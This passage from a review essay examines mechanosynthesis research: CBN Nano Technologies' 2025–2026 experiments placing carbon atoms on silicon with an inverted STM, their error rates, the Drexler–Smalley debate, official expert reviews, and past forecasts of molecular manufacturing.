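Two other groups succeeded at this in 2017, within months of each other. In one of the experiments, described in *Atomic White-Out*, Huff, Labidi and colleagues (2017) first used a pulse of about 2.3 volts to knock a hydrogen atom off the surface. The atom ended up on the end of the tip about half the time and landed nearby in 30 percent of cases. In the rest, they could not find it. With a hydrogen atom on the tip, they set the voltage to zero and lowered the tip over a bare silicon atom until the hydrogen bonded to it. They had used force to place an atom at a chosen site and form a covalent bond between two different elements. The technique is useful for correcting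 mistakes in circuits made of bare silicon sites. But hydrogen ordinarily forms only one bond, so it closes off a site instead of providing a place to attach the next atom.

The fellowship ended in 2014. In a January 2015 grant proposal, *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*, Moriarty, Jarvis and colleagues counted seventeen papers on force microscopy since 2008, including work on automating tip preparation. They wrote that nobody had yet built a three-dimensional object one atom at a time, and proposed to try it with compounds such as gallium arsenide.

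### The unknown tip

An experimenter who uses an ordinary STM or AFM tip does not know how the atoms at its end are arranged, and working with diamond made this problem worse. Diagrams usually show a neat point ending in a single atom. Alonso Perez and colleagues set such a diagram beside an electron-microscope picture of a tip that looks mangled, even though they had used it to take sharp images and move cesium atoms precisely.

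A misshapen tip can produce a clear image because the STM's current falls steeply with distance. If one atom sticks out slightly farther than the rest, it carries most of the current. The image reveals little about the atoms around that one, which may get in the way or react when the tip moves closer. A tip can also have several such points, and the one carrying the current can change during a scan. The physicist John Pethica once said that every probe microscopist has a guilty secret, a pile of images that nobody can explain because nobody knows what the tip looked like.

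Building with the tip makes the problem worse, because each placement can change the tip's shape. Researchers reshape a bad tip by pressing it into the surface, and placing an atom requires similar contact. In work published in 2026, the Nottingham group loaded a tip by pushing it five nanometers into copper, then released five single atoms in a row. They describe such a run as an exception, because the tip often releases a cluster next. Another group, however, has released single copper atoms far more consistently.

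Picking up a known molecule improves control over the end of the tip. The Nottingham group put a fullerene of 60 carbon atoms on a tip and scanned it over silicon atoms that were sharper than the molecule. Each silicon atom produced a five-lobed image of the fullerene, showing that one of its pentagons faced down. But this method doesn't reveal the part of the tip that holds the molecule in place. Huff and colleagues had the same difficulty with hydrogen. The part of the tip behind the hydrogen was never exactly the same twice, and they thought this was probably why the distance needed for the transfer varied.

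A flexible molecule on the tip can also create false features in an image. The Nottingham group saw bright lines between neighboring molecules where they expected hydrogen bonds, which are weak links. Prokop Hapala, Pavel Jelinek and colleagues then reproduced such lines with a model that contained no electrons between the molecules, only simple forces that bent the tip sideways. Another team found similar lines between atoms that were not bonded. A sharp image that matches the experimenter's expectations therefore does not by itself prove that a bond has formed.

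In mechanosynthesis, the tip is one of the two reactants. If its structure is unknown, an experimenter cannot tell whether a reaction failed because the calculation was wrong or because the tip was unsuitable, and may be unable to repeat a success after the tip changes. Moriarty had argued in 2005 that a bare tip did not count as a mechanosynthesis tool, because Drexler and Merkle had specified molecules with a known, chosen chemistry. Barrera and colleagues later avoided the problem by inverting the arrangement, using molecules standing on the surface to image the tip and react with it.

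## The 2025–2026 experiments that placed carbon on silicon

The researchers who inverted the microscope work for CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that grew out of the theoretical work on carbon-placing tools. Damian Allis, who designed an all-hydrocarbon tool with Drexler in 2005, recounts the company's history in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, on his blog Somewhereville. In 2008 he joined Nanofactory Corporation alongside "two of the most prominent proponents of diamondoid nanotechnology." He does not name them, but Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of the main experimental papers. Canadian Bank Note Company, which makes banknotes and passports, bought the firm in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies. Its staff now includes Taleana Huff, who led the 2017 experiment that bonded single hydrogen atoms to silicon.

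Canada's innovation minister promised the company C$40 million (Government of Canada, *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*, 2019). Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, put the total cost of the five-year project at C$220 million. Canadian Bank Note was to supply C$180 million of that, according to the technology news site BetaKit. Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* gives a slightly lower total of C$212 million and reports that the banknote printer was interested because it hoped to make currency with embedded microscopic material that only a special scanner could detect. By either figure, the planned budget was more than fifty times Moriarty's grant for the attempt on diamond.

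### How the inverted microscope works

An ordinary STM moves a sharp tip of unknown structure over a flat surface of known structure. Barrera and colleagues instead put a flat silicon crystal on the moving part and stood sharp molecules on the surface below. Each molecule acts as an upward-pointing tip, so the microscope images the silicon as it passes over the molecule. The team builds on this silicon.

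The moving part is a silicon chip three millimeters square with a pyramid about 0.2 millimeters tall. Heating the chip to 1,200 °C for five minutes leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometers across at the top of the pyramid. The team could reheat a chip at least a dozen times and get a clean terrace each time. Earlier, they had tried to form crystalline silicon tips inside the microscope by pressing a tip into the surface and applying a high voltage, which took from a few hours to a month per tip.

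The molecule has a cage like adamantane's, with one germanium atom in place of a carbon. Three flexible legs end in oxygen atoms that bond to the silicon below. The germanium sits at the top and holds a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. Chemists make the molecule in ordinary glassware, warm it to 39 °C in a vacuum and let a little of the vapor settle on the silicon. Many molecules land in the wrong position, but those that stand upright are the tallest and give the clearest images, so the team can pick them out.

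A single operation takes five steps.

1. The operator images the build site with one molecule and chooses a target.
2. Raising the voltage to about 4 volts knocks the iodine off that molecule and exposes a reactive carbon atom. The image changes, and its apparent height jumps by 0.2 to 0.3 nanometers.
3. The operator lines the molecule up with the target, sets the voltage to zero and switches off the circuit that normally keeps the gap constant.
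4. The microscope brings the two surfaces closer by a set distance, parts them again and takes another image. If nothing has changed, it repeats the approach 0.05 nanometers deeper.
5. When the image does change, the operator moves to a molecule that still has its iodine and images the build site again.

The team checked the second step with ultraviolet light, which is known to break carbon–iodine bonds. Molecules on an illuminated surface showed the same jump in height and the same change in image.

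This arrangement avoids several difficulties in earlier work. The tool is a molecule of known structure, and a fresh one replaces it after each reaction. The iodine cap keeps loaded tools from ruining one another in storage, a problem that had shown up in the 2004 simulations. Moriarty had judged that putting down one tool, picking up another and returning to the same site was far beyond existing capability. In the inverted microscope, the build site is on the moving part, so the operator slides it over to the next molecule and finds the same site in the new image.

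An August 2025 paper from the company described a smaller germanium compound that instead carries one carbon atom with two hydrogens. In Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), Allis called this "nearly the smallest feedstock one could come up with" for building with carbon.

### Removing single hydrogen atoms

Barrera and colleagues reported the first reaction in December 2025. They covered the build site with hydrogen, activated a molecule and used it to pull off one hydrogen atom. They calculated that the hydrogen has about 2 electronvolts less energy on the molecule's carbon than on the silicon. When the gap between the molecule and the surface is wide, a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts prevents the transfer. The barrier shrinks and then disappears as the gap closes, so the reaction can happen even at 4 kelvins, where heat gives almost no help.

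The team removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, the figure repeated in summaries of the work. According to the paper's supplement, the tool took the intended atom in 20 of those trials and a different one in the other seven. In the one failure, the molecule apparently broke between approaches. The next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area.

The team then tried to remove a second hydrogen atom across the groove between two rows of silicon atoms, to make a pair of bare sites. Each of the 24 attempts removed one atom, and 21 produced the intended pair. Multiplying the two on-target rates gives about a 63 percent chance of making the pair correctly from scratch. These were early tests, and some misses can be corrected because a bare site can hop between the two atoms of a silicon pair, and the team could move it back by scanning over it.

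### Placing carbon

In May 2026, Cowie and colleagues used the same molecule to add carbon. They first used voltage pulses to make a pair of bare silicon sites on either side of a groove, so electrons prepared the site and only the transfer of carbon was mechanical. They removed the tool's iodine some distance away to keep it off the build site, then centered the tool beneath the two bare sites.

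Their simulation shows how the transfer probably happens. As the surfaces approach, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the bare silicon atoms. As the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, leaving the carbon pair upright on the silicon, attached at one end. The free end then tips over and bonds to the second bare silicon atom, so the pair bridges the groove.

The carbon pair ended up in this position in 184 of 197 attempts (93 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 89 to 96 percent). The team repeated the operation with fresh molecules to place nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in the shape of an X. The pairs stayed intact for days to weeks while the microscope kept working at 4 kelvins.

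The team also brought an activated tool up to a carbon pair already in place. The new pair bonded to it, forming a chain of four carbon atoms across the groove. Hla's group had used electric current to join two carbon rings on copper in 2000. This team instead formed a carbon–carbon bond at a chosen site by moving the reactants together at zero voltage. Any carbon solid built by mechanosynthesis would need this kind of step.

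To make two four-carbon chains side by side, the team placed one pair of carbon atoms, added a second pair beside it, extended one pair into a chain and then extended the other. The team placed the second pair correctly in 71 of 73 attempts. The first extension worked in 45 of 49 attempts and the second in 27 of 32. If the outcomes are independent, all four steps would succeed in about 70 percent of runs.

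Across the 351 attempts, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface nine times instead of leaving carbon, and it seems to have pulled out a silicon atom once. Eleven attempts left features that the team could neither repeat nor explain. The last extension also produced the same wrong structure more than once, perhaps because the new carbon bonded to the neighboring finished chain. The 84 percent success rate for that step comes from only 32 trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from 68 to 93 percent. But one would expect neighboring structures to cause trouble as a build site fills up.

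These rates cover only attempts that began with a working molecule and a correctly prepared site. Barrera and colleagues had found that only some molecules gave good images of hydrogen-covered silicon, and that some broke during scanning or an approach. The success rate for the whole procedure, including preparation, is therefore lower.

### How the team identified the carbon

An STM image does not directly show which elements are present, so Cowie and colleagues infer from several observations that the new feature is a carbon pair. The tool's own image changes after the transfer, and it changes differently when the tool has taken a hydrogen atom. The feature matches a simulated image of a carbon pair across the groove. Unlike the common defects of this surface, it sits in the middle of a groove.

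The best support comes from making the same carbon pairs in a different way. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, started with acetylene on bare silicon. Electrons from an ordinary metal tip, at 3.2 volts or more, could strip both hydrogen atoms from the molecule's two carbon atoms. This left three kinds of feature. Stronger pulses turned some of these into others but never back into acetylene, as expected if all three were the same carbon pair in different positions. One of the three bridges the groove as the mechanically placed pairs do.

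This identification rests on the fact that the acetylene supplied the carbon, as well as on simulated images. It is not independent confirmation, because MacLean and colleagues work for the same company. They also chose among simulation methods partly by how well their images fitted the experiment.

The case for the four-carbon chain is weaker because nobody has made the chain by another route. The tool's image changes in the same way as when the tool deposits a carbon pair, and calculations put the proposed chain's energy more than 2 electronvolts below that of the alternatives. The simulated image mostly matches the real one, but it contains a narrow gap that the real image does not show. Cowie and colleagues attribute this mismatch to limited resolution.

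### Which bond breaks

Just before the surfaces separate, the carbon pair is bonded to germanium on one side and silicon on the other. Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection applies if the silicon–carbon bond breaks first.

Cowie and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium–carbon bond and 5.139 for the silicon–carbon bond. This small difference favors the carbon staying on the tool, and at 0.061 electronvolts it is far larger than the typical energy of thermal motion at 4 kelvins, which is about 0.0003 electronvolts. If these bond strengths alone decided the outcome, the tool would almost never leave its carbon on the silicon, but in the experiment it did so more than nine times in ten.

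There are several possible reasons. DFT calculations are commonly wrong by more than 0.061 electronvolts, and these used small stand-in molecules instead of a whole crystal. Pulling breaks the bond that first reaches its limit under tension, which is not necessarily the one with the lowest total energy. That limit depends on the bond's shape and angle and on how the atoms behind it give way. Two bonds also hold the carbon pair to the surface once its free end has bonded to the second silicon atom.

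Cowie and colleagues also simulated the whole approach and withdrawal, and the simulated carbon transferred, with the energy falling overall. But they published the simulation together with the measurements, so a reader cannot treat it as a successful advance prediction. Calculation could suggest germanium as a good atom to hold the carbon, but researchers needed an experiment to learn how often the carbon would come off. This fits the earlier dispute over dimer tools, where a change in how researchers simulated the withdrawal reversed the result.

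### Bare silicon and a redesigned tool

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026) reported that on silicon without a hydrogen coating, the tool donated carbon in 107 of 197 attempts, or about 54 percent. Often it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Three bonds hold each surface silicon atom in place, and each has less than half the calculated strength of the bonds on either side of the carbon pair. If these three bonds break one after another, the tool can carry the atom away.

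Even when the carbon stayed, it could settle in any of three arrangements, which limited the team to about five operations in a row when they wanted a particular structure. At a success rate of 54 percent per step, five successive donations would all succeed about one time in 21.

The tool was the same one that succeeded 93 percent of the time in the May experiments, but the surface around the target was different. Preparing the site therefore mattered as much as designing the tool. On hydrogen-covered silicon, the two bare sites were the only places nearby with unused bonds, which left few other places for the carbon to attach.

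Blue and colleagues then designed a tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more firmly, with a calculated bond strength of 5.488 electronvolts. They also shortened the legs so that the molecule could attach to the surface in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvins and all 100 attempts at 77 kelvins, and it never left its carbon behind. This time the experiment agreed with the calculations, in which the tool's bond was about 0.3 electronvolts stronger than the silicon–carbon bond.

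The team used this tool at 77 kelvins to remove about ten silicon atoms in an L shape. One operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, and they removed it with another tool. This was a simple form of error correction, in which a person noticed a specific mistake and used a reaction that fixed it.

A run of 100 successes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. At that rate, a structure that needed a hundred removals would be built correctly only about one time in 20.

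### How errors add up

The team measured a failure rate of about 7 percent for carbon. If each placement succeeds 93 percent of the time and failures are independent, the chance that *n* placements all succeed is 0.93ⁿ. For the nine pairs in the X, that is about 52 percent. For a hundred placements, it is 0.07 percent, or about one attempt in 1,400.

Repairs would greatly raise the chance of a perfect structure. If the operator notices every failure, can always restore the site and then has a 93 percent chance of success on the next try, that chance would be as follows.

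| Repair attempts allowed per placement | 9 placements | 100 placements | 1,000 placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 0.07% | Practically zero |
| One | 96% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Two | 99.7% | 97% | 71% |

The operator already inspects the site by taking an image with the inverted microscope after every attempt. Restoring the site is harder. If a tool takes a hydrogen atom by mistake, Huff's 2017 technique might put one back. MacLean and colleagues suggest that voltage pulses might move a carbon pair that has settled in the wrong arrangement. But nobody has a way to repair the 11 unexplained features among the 351 attempts. If the team could fix every error except those, an attempt to build a structure of a hundred placements would still succeed only about 4 percent of the time.

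Building larger machines would require far greater reliability. If something as large as the four-million-atom arm in *Nanosystems* were built from carbon pairs, it would come out perfect half the time only if no more than about one placement in 2.9 million left an uncorrected error. A design that tolerated some misplaced atoms could be built less reliably, but someone would have to find out which errors it could tolerate.

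### What this settles between Drexler and Smalley

Smalley argued that a machine would need a separate manipulator for every atom near the reaction. In the May experiments, one molecule carried the carbon, and during the reaction the microscope moved the build site only toward and away from the molecule. Bonds within the molecule and the crystal controlled the other atoms. The sticky fingers objection fails for this reaction too, because the tool released its carbon in most attempts.

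*Mechanosynthesis* concludes that in these systems the two objections were "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions." It appeared in a cryonics publication, whose readers hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen patients, so the publication has an interest in the answer, but the conclusion is correct. The reactions also took place in a vacuum, which contradicts the claim in Smalley's last letter that such a system needs a liquid.

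Smalley was right about some of the chemistry. Neighboring atoms do affect the outcome, as the difference between 93 and 54 percent shows, and on bare silicon the tool often stuck to an atom it was meant to leave alone. He was wrong to conclude that no design could deal with these effects. The experiments have not tested the most crowded cases, however. Moriarty and Finney had argued about a reaction in which two tools work on one site at once, but CBN's method uses one tool at a time on an open, flat terrace.

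The experiments provide much less evidence about Smalley's prediction of "a very, very short list" of usable reactions. The company has published mechanical methods for removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing a carbon pair on silicon and adding another pair to it. In June, *Additive Mechanosynthesis of C2H Moieties on Si(100):H Using Inverted-Mode STM* (Rohe, 2026) also reported the transfer of carbon pairs carrying one or two hydrogen atoms. The list is still short, and no experiment has come close to a closed set of reactions like Freitas and Merkle's simulated toolset.

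In his blog post, Allis writes that the company's results resolved "a feasibility debate that had stood at the center" of nanotechnology for over three decades. They do settle one part of that debate, whether a tool can direct single reactions by position. His description of them as the first cases of mechanosynthesis that add or remove atoms is too broad, because Oyabu's group removed and replaced single silicon atoms using mechanical force in 2003, and Huff's group placed hydrogen in 2017. The new achievement is using a designed molecule to place carbon at sites that had been empty, and then building on that carbon.

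### What the experiments did not build

None of the products is diamond, in which each carbon atom has single bonds to four others in a rigid three-dimensional framework. The longest structure from these experiments is a chain of four carbon atoms with silicon at both ends. Nobody has yet joined such chains into a solid or put a second layer on top of them. Silicon is also a relatively convenient surface, as Moriarty's group found when it gave up on diamond.

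Each tool works only once. After it transfers its carbon, it stays on the surface, and the operator moves to another molecule that chemists made in a flask. A nanofactory would have to recharge and reuse its tools. CBN's microscope performs one operation at a time, with a series of approaches and images in between. It needs an ultrahigh vacuum, and all the carbon placements took place at about 4 kelvins.

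The microscope is also an ordinary large machine. The experiments show that a stiff instrument of that size can guide a reaction, but they do not test Drexler's small arms, bearings and motors, or the sorting rotors that would keep a factory clean. None of the structures made so far can move, place atoms or copy itself.

### Competing interests and replication

Blue and colleagues declare that they all are or were affiliated with the company, which wants to commercialize the technology and has filed patents on parts of the work. They withhold their data as intellectual property but invite reasonable requests from academics. Without the data, outsiders cannot count the trials again, or see how the team classified an ambiguous image or decided which attempts to include.

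They could, however, try the experiment. The papers describe how to synthesize the molecules, heat the chips and carry out each approach, and other laboratories have microscopes that work at 4 kelvins. *Mechanosynthesis* lists independent replication among the open questions. The most useful replication would measure the success rate again and identify the carbon by some method other than matching STM images to simulations. Such a check matters most for the four-carbon chain, which is the only evidence so far that the method can build carbon on carbon.

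## What expert reviews and forecasts concluded

Between 2004 and 2015, four groups assessed molecular nanotechnology or ways to develop it. At that time, no one had yet placed carbon on silicon mechanically. The two official reviews, one British and one American, covered the subject in about six pages in total.

### The Royal Society's two pages

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society (the country's academy of sciences) and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the opportunities and risks of nanotechnology. They published *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* in July 2004. GiveWell found only two pages in it on Drexler's ideas. There the academies wrote that they had seen "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed work, and that most scientists believed a mechanical self-replicating nano-robot was impossible.

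Two of their reasons were Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections. They also cited George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who doubted that such a machine could manage the energy its reactions would absorb and release. They argued too that atoms in the surrounding gas or liquid would keep knocking the machine off target. According to GiveWell, their only sources were the Drexler–Smalley exchange, Whitesides's opinion and one paper by Drexler and Phoenix. The two pages cite no survey of scientists.

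The machine the academies described picks atoms out of its surroundings and can make any object, including a copy of itself. It resembles the popular idea of 1986 more than the sealed factory in *Nanosystems*, which would contain no gas or liquid to disturb the tools. Whitesides's doubt still applies to the factory, which would have to get rid of its heat. The academies concluded only that a mechanical self-assembler was "well beyond the current state of knowledge," a much weaker claim than that it was impossible. Their conclusion was true in 2004, but it could also be true of a technology that people will eventually build.

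### How Congress changed the question

The US Congress nearly ordered a direct study of Drexler's proposal. An earlier version of the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act called for an evaluation of "molecular manufacturing", with a timeline and a research agenda if possible. According to a 2004 commentary in The New Atlantis, which took Drexler's side, lawmakers changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly" very late in the process. The commentary criticized the new study as useless, since chemists could already make molecules assemble themselves.

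The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for existing nanotechnology companies, had lobbied for the change. The New Atlantis reports that one of the alliance's officials admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. The alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" was responsible. In remarks to US News that the Foresight Institute reprinted, he said neither legitimate scientists nor Congress wanted to play with "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions." The admission shows that the industry wanted the study removed, but not that Congress dropped it for that reason.

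The exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* came too late to have caused the change. The House debated the final bill on November 20, 2003, the magazine published the exchange on December 1, and the act became law on December 3. Smalley's 2001 article and the public fear of grey goo had more time to influence lawmakers.

Some politicians still used Drexler's ideas to promote the bill. Representative Michael Burgess told the House that the world was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication." The New Atlantis concluded that Washington believed it was paying for Drexler's version of nanotechnology. A few speeches and a White House web page are weak evidence of what Congress believed, but they show that supporters promoted the program with a vision that the law did not require anyone to evaluate.

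### What the National Research Council concluded

The National Research Council, which conducts reviews for the US national academies, did the study as part of an evaluation of the whole federal nanotechnology program, published as *A Matter of Size* (2006). James Williams, a materials scientist at Ohio State University, chaired the committee of 23, and the physicist Cherry Murray was vice chair. The members came from universities, the Union of Concerned Scientists, the X Prize Foundation, a church in California, and companies such as IBM. It was a reasonable panel for judging a program that spent about $1.1 billion a year, but not a panel of specialists in mechanosynthesis.

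The American review was not fully independent of the British one. Mark Welland, who had worked on the British study, advised the American committee as a consultant, and Whitesides was one of the twelve outside experts who commented on its draft.

The committee held a workshop on self-assembly in February 2005. It easily answered the question in the law, since manufacturers already used self-assembly to make membranes and simple medical sensors. It then chose to consider whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision, a broader question close to the one Congress had removed.

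Its reason was that simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors, which become more likely as the number of parts grows. Complex products therefore need something more, such as machinery that limits how parts can move or a process that removes bad parts before the next stage.

The National Research Council committee wrote that a factory for large objects would need to make very few errors, work very fast and waste almost no energy as heat. It acknowledged that *Nanosystems* argues that machines could do all three, and it identified no specific flaw in the arguments. But it found them difficult to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. It also pointed out that calculating that a structure is stable does not show how to build it.

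The committee's central conclusion was that the "range of chemical reaction cycles, error rates, speed of operation, and thermodynamic efficiencies" such systems could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time." It used the same phrase about which lines of research might lead to systems far more capable than living things.

This was a judgment about what people knew in 2006. The committee did not find the technology feasible or impossible, so anyone who cites the report for either conclusion is misreading it. The 2026 experiments have since supplied a few of the missing demonstrations, with measured error rates for individual reactions, but they provide no comparable measurement of a factory's speed or efficiency.

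The American committee described scientists' views differently than the British academies did. It reported that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it too early to predict what such systems could ultimately do, which is a much weaker judgment than "impossible". Like the academies, it cited no survey. The difference may come partly from the subject, because the academies asked about self-replicating robots and the committee asked about manufacturing systems.

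The committee explained what kind of work *Nanosystems* was by comparing it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and to studies of space elevators, which would climb a cable from the ground. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, while nobody has built a space elevator. The comparison is fair to Drexler, but it doesn't help predict which of the two his proposal will resemble.

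The committee favored funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to theoretical models and a long-term vision. It suggested they start by choosing a few basic steps on which everything else depends. Supporters welcomed this in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The title is accurate but incomplete. The committee did not propose a program to build a nanofactory, and it wrote that the existing arguments did not yet amount to a research plan.

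Drexler told GiveWell in 2014 that there had been pressure to prevent the study and then to make its conclusion negative. He also said the recommendation for further research had disappeared from the executive summary. He was not a neutral witness, but the lobbying in Congress makes the first part of his account easier to believe.

According to an appendix to the National Research Council report, Congress had also asked whether standards or guidelines were needed for self-replicating machines, their release into nature and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence. The committee decided that assessing such topics would be "premature and speculative at best", so the main official review in the United States covered the health and environmental risks of existing materials but not the dangers that had made the subject famous.

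### The roadmap and GiveWell's interviews

In 2007, sponsors including the research organization Battelle, the Foresight Institute, Zyvex Labs and Sun Microsystems worked with several US national laboratories to produce a roadmap for atomically precise manufacturing. A roadmap describes how to develop a technology, so its existence is not much evidence that the technology will work. Drexler later said the 2007 roadmap had little visible impact. He thought it may have had the wrong sponsors and too few influential participants, and that its recommendations were diffuse. By 2014, he wanted a more focused roadmap built around concrete lines of development.

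GiveWell's 2015 review, which Open Philanthropy also publishes, was meant to help a philanthropic funder decide whether the technology's risks deserved more of its attention. Nick Beckstead prepared the review and disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. He interviewed two proponents (Drexler and Phoenix), two critics (Jones and Moriarty), and Adam Marblestone, an MIT scientist who advised the funder. Beckstead did not try to judge the technical arguments, so the review is best read as a record of informed opinion.

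Drexler said that development within ten years would be "hard to rule out" if people agreed on a route and set up a well-funded, well-run program. Without such a change, he expected it to take a long time. Moriarty optimistically estimated that scanning probe microscopes might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, and he thought advanced manufacturing was extremely unlikely before then. Drexler's ten years would start only once such a program was set up, which nobody had done, so the two forecasts conflict less than they seem to.

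The interviewees thought that a careful observer would see dangerous capabilities coming, unless someone developed them in secret. Phoenix believed a government could develop them secretly in as little as ten years by hiring scientists not prominent enough to be missed. Marblestone replied that people would notice gaps in chemical shipments, funding and researchers' time. He also argued that secrecy would slow the work, because early progress in a field depends on chance discoveries like the folding of DNA into designed shapes.

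Marblestone told GiveWell that there was no focused effort toward molecular manufacturing. But Nanofactory Corporation, the forerunner of CBN Nano Technologies, had existed since at least 2008. So a well-informed scientist could overlook an early project that was not especially secret. This does not show that anyone could hide a working factory, because the company was small and had built nothing dangerous.

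### Whether the dispute held back research

Drexler blamed slow progress on the lack of agreement about feasibility and which route to take. Jones thought the main cause was the difficulty of the science. He told GiveWell that Eigler's work with single atoms had attracted investors, who withdrew when the advances they hoped for did not come. But he also suspected that the competitive, specialized American research system discouraged ambitious goals like Drexler's.

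The funding record partly supports both men. British public money paid for Moriarty's attempt on diamond in 2008, where the obstacle was the surface. CBN's funding came later and was much larger. Jones had estimated that about £10 million a year for ten years would probably produce progress in the field. CBN planned to spend roughly the same total, C$220 million, in half the time, although Jones had in mind soft, biological machines. The company produced the first mechanical placements of carbon on silicon, which suggests that a lack of money had been holding back work on single reactions. It is much less clear that money would be enough to build a factory.

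The dispute also affected who studied the subject. Moriarty said in 2014 that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well, and that nobody had formally published a comprehensive critique of it. Miles Brundage, who studied the governance of technology, told Beckstead that scholars of responsible innovation saw the episode as a warning against paying attention to distant technologies. They focused on nearer-term issues such as nanoparticles, so few academics had a professional reason to follow proponents' work.

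### Forecasts that came too early

Proponents' forecasts have generally been much too early. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes a 1999 forecast in which Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010." He reported that Drexler had been giving a rough date of 2015 a few years earlier, and suspected that the schedule had since sped up. In the early 2000s, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology called a fabricator within a decade plausible. Jones replied in 2004 that this would be highly implausible even if scientists already understood all the underlying science, and no fabricator was built in that time.

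In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected "full-scale nanotechnology in the 2020s." He meant tabletop units that could make any physically possible product from a software description, and machines that could replace the store of genetic information in a cell's nucleus. He based the date on a trend of technology's smallest features shrinking about fourfold every ten years. At that rate, most electronics and many mechanical devices would have features smaller than 100 nanometers by the 2020s.

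In 2006 the National Research Council used the same rate, expressed as a halving of feature size every five years, and got a very different date. It calculated that industrial lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, starting from the 90-nanometer chips of the time. By 2029 the trend would give features of about 4 nanometers, still more than a dozen atoms wide. The committee added that nobody could predict whether the trend would last.

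Kurzweil's trend was also the wrong kind of evidence, because chip makers print and etch patterns, and making those patterns smaller does not show that a tool can bond a reactive molecule at a chosen site. As Kurzweil acknowledged, electronics already had features smaller than 100 nanometers when he wrote, but this had not brought assemblers any closer. He also cited working molecular motors of 58 and 78 atoms. These show that a small molecule can turn when light or a chemical reaction supplies energy, but not that a machine can build such a molecule by positioning its parts.

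The Nanofactory Collaboration had a more detailed schedule. Its researchers planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then assemble complex structures under programmed control, then run many such operations in parallel. They expected to finish these steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. They received less money than they wanted, which explains part of the delay. By late 2026, experimenters had managed only something like the first step, on silicon instead of diamond.

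| Forecast | What the forecaster expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Assemblers within 10 to 50 years | Ten years left |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Molecular nanotechnology by 2010 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2003 | Full-scale nanotechnology in the 2020s | Three years left, with no assembler |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, early 2000s | A fabricator plausible within a decade | Missed |
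| Nanofactory Collaboration | Parallel assembly by 2023, commercial nanofactories by 2030 | First date missed |
| Moriarty, 2014 | Small objects built atom by atom in about 30 years, at best | Not yet testable |

Each missed date counts against the forecaster's judgment of development time, but says little about whether physics allows a nanofactory.

### The 2023 verdict that the research was "fairly dead"

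*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, written in September 2023 by a computational physicist under the name titotal, made the opposite mistake in judging that research on diamondoid mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead at the moment." titotal had reviewed the published simulations and asked Moriarty about the experiments on diamond. The Nanofactory Collaboration seemed to have ended in the early 2010s, and titotal could find hardly any mention of the topic in the literature after 2013.

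But the private program that later placed carbon on silicon was already under way. The banknote printer that owned it had won public backing from Canada's government in 2019, and the program's later co-authors included Freitas and Merkle, who had led the collaboration that had supposedly ended. Titotal had measured activity mainly by academic publications, a poor method when companies can work for years before reporting results. A search for the field's usual terms could also easily miss news about a banknote printer.

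The essay was more careful than its best-known phrase suggests. Titotal defended the work as good research and wrote that a new technique might revive it. Titotal also suggested that the original project might have produced something experimentally useful if it had examined silicon as well as carbon. CBN's success was close to this, since it came from building on silicon, and its inverted microscope was the kind of new technique titotal had allowed for.

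Titotal also guessed that nanofactories, if they are possible at all, were at least 60 years away "at the current rate of research", which means 2083 at the earliest. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 do not refute this guess, because a four-carbon chain is very far from a factory. But titotal underestimated how much research was going on, and so assumed too low a rate. Even the correct rate would not have been enough for a sound estimate, because nobody knows how many problems lie between a few reliable reactions and a working factory.

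Estimates of whether such a factory is possible at all vary even more. In the comments on the essay, titotal put the chance that a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory could exist at 10 percent or less, because a single unworkable step would prevent it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, put it at perhaps 80 percent. Both thought it at least 95 percent likely that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria was possible if designers could use any material. Neither derived these figures from a model, and titotal described the answers as personal guesses.

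## How much experimentation development would need

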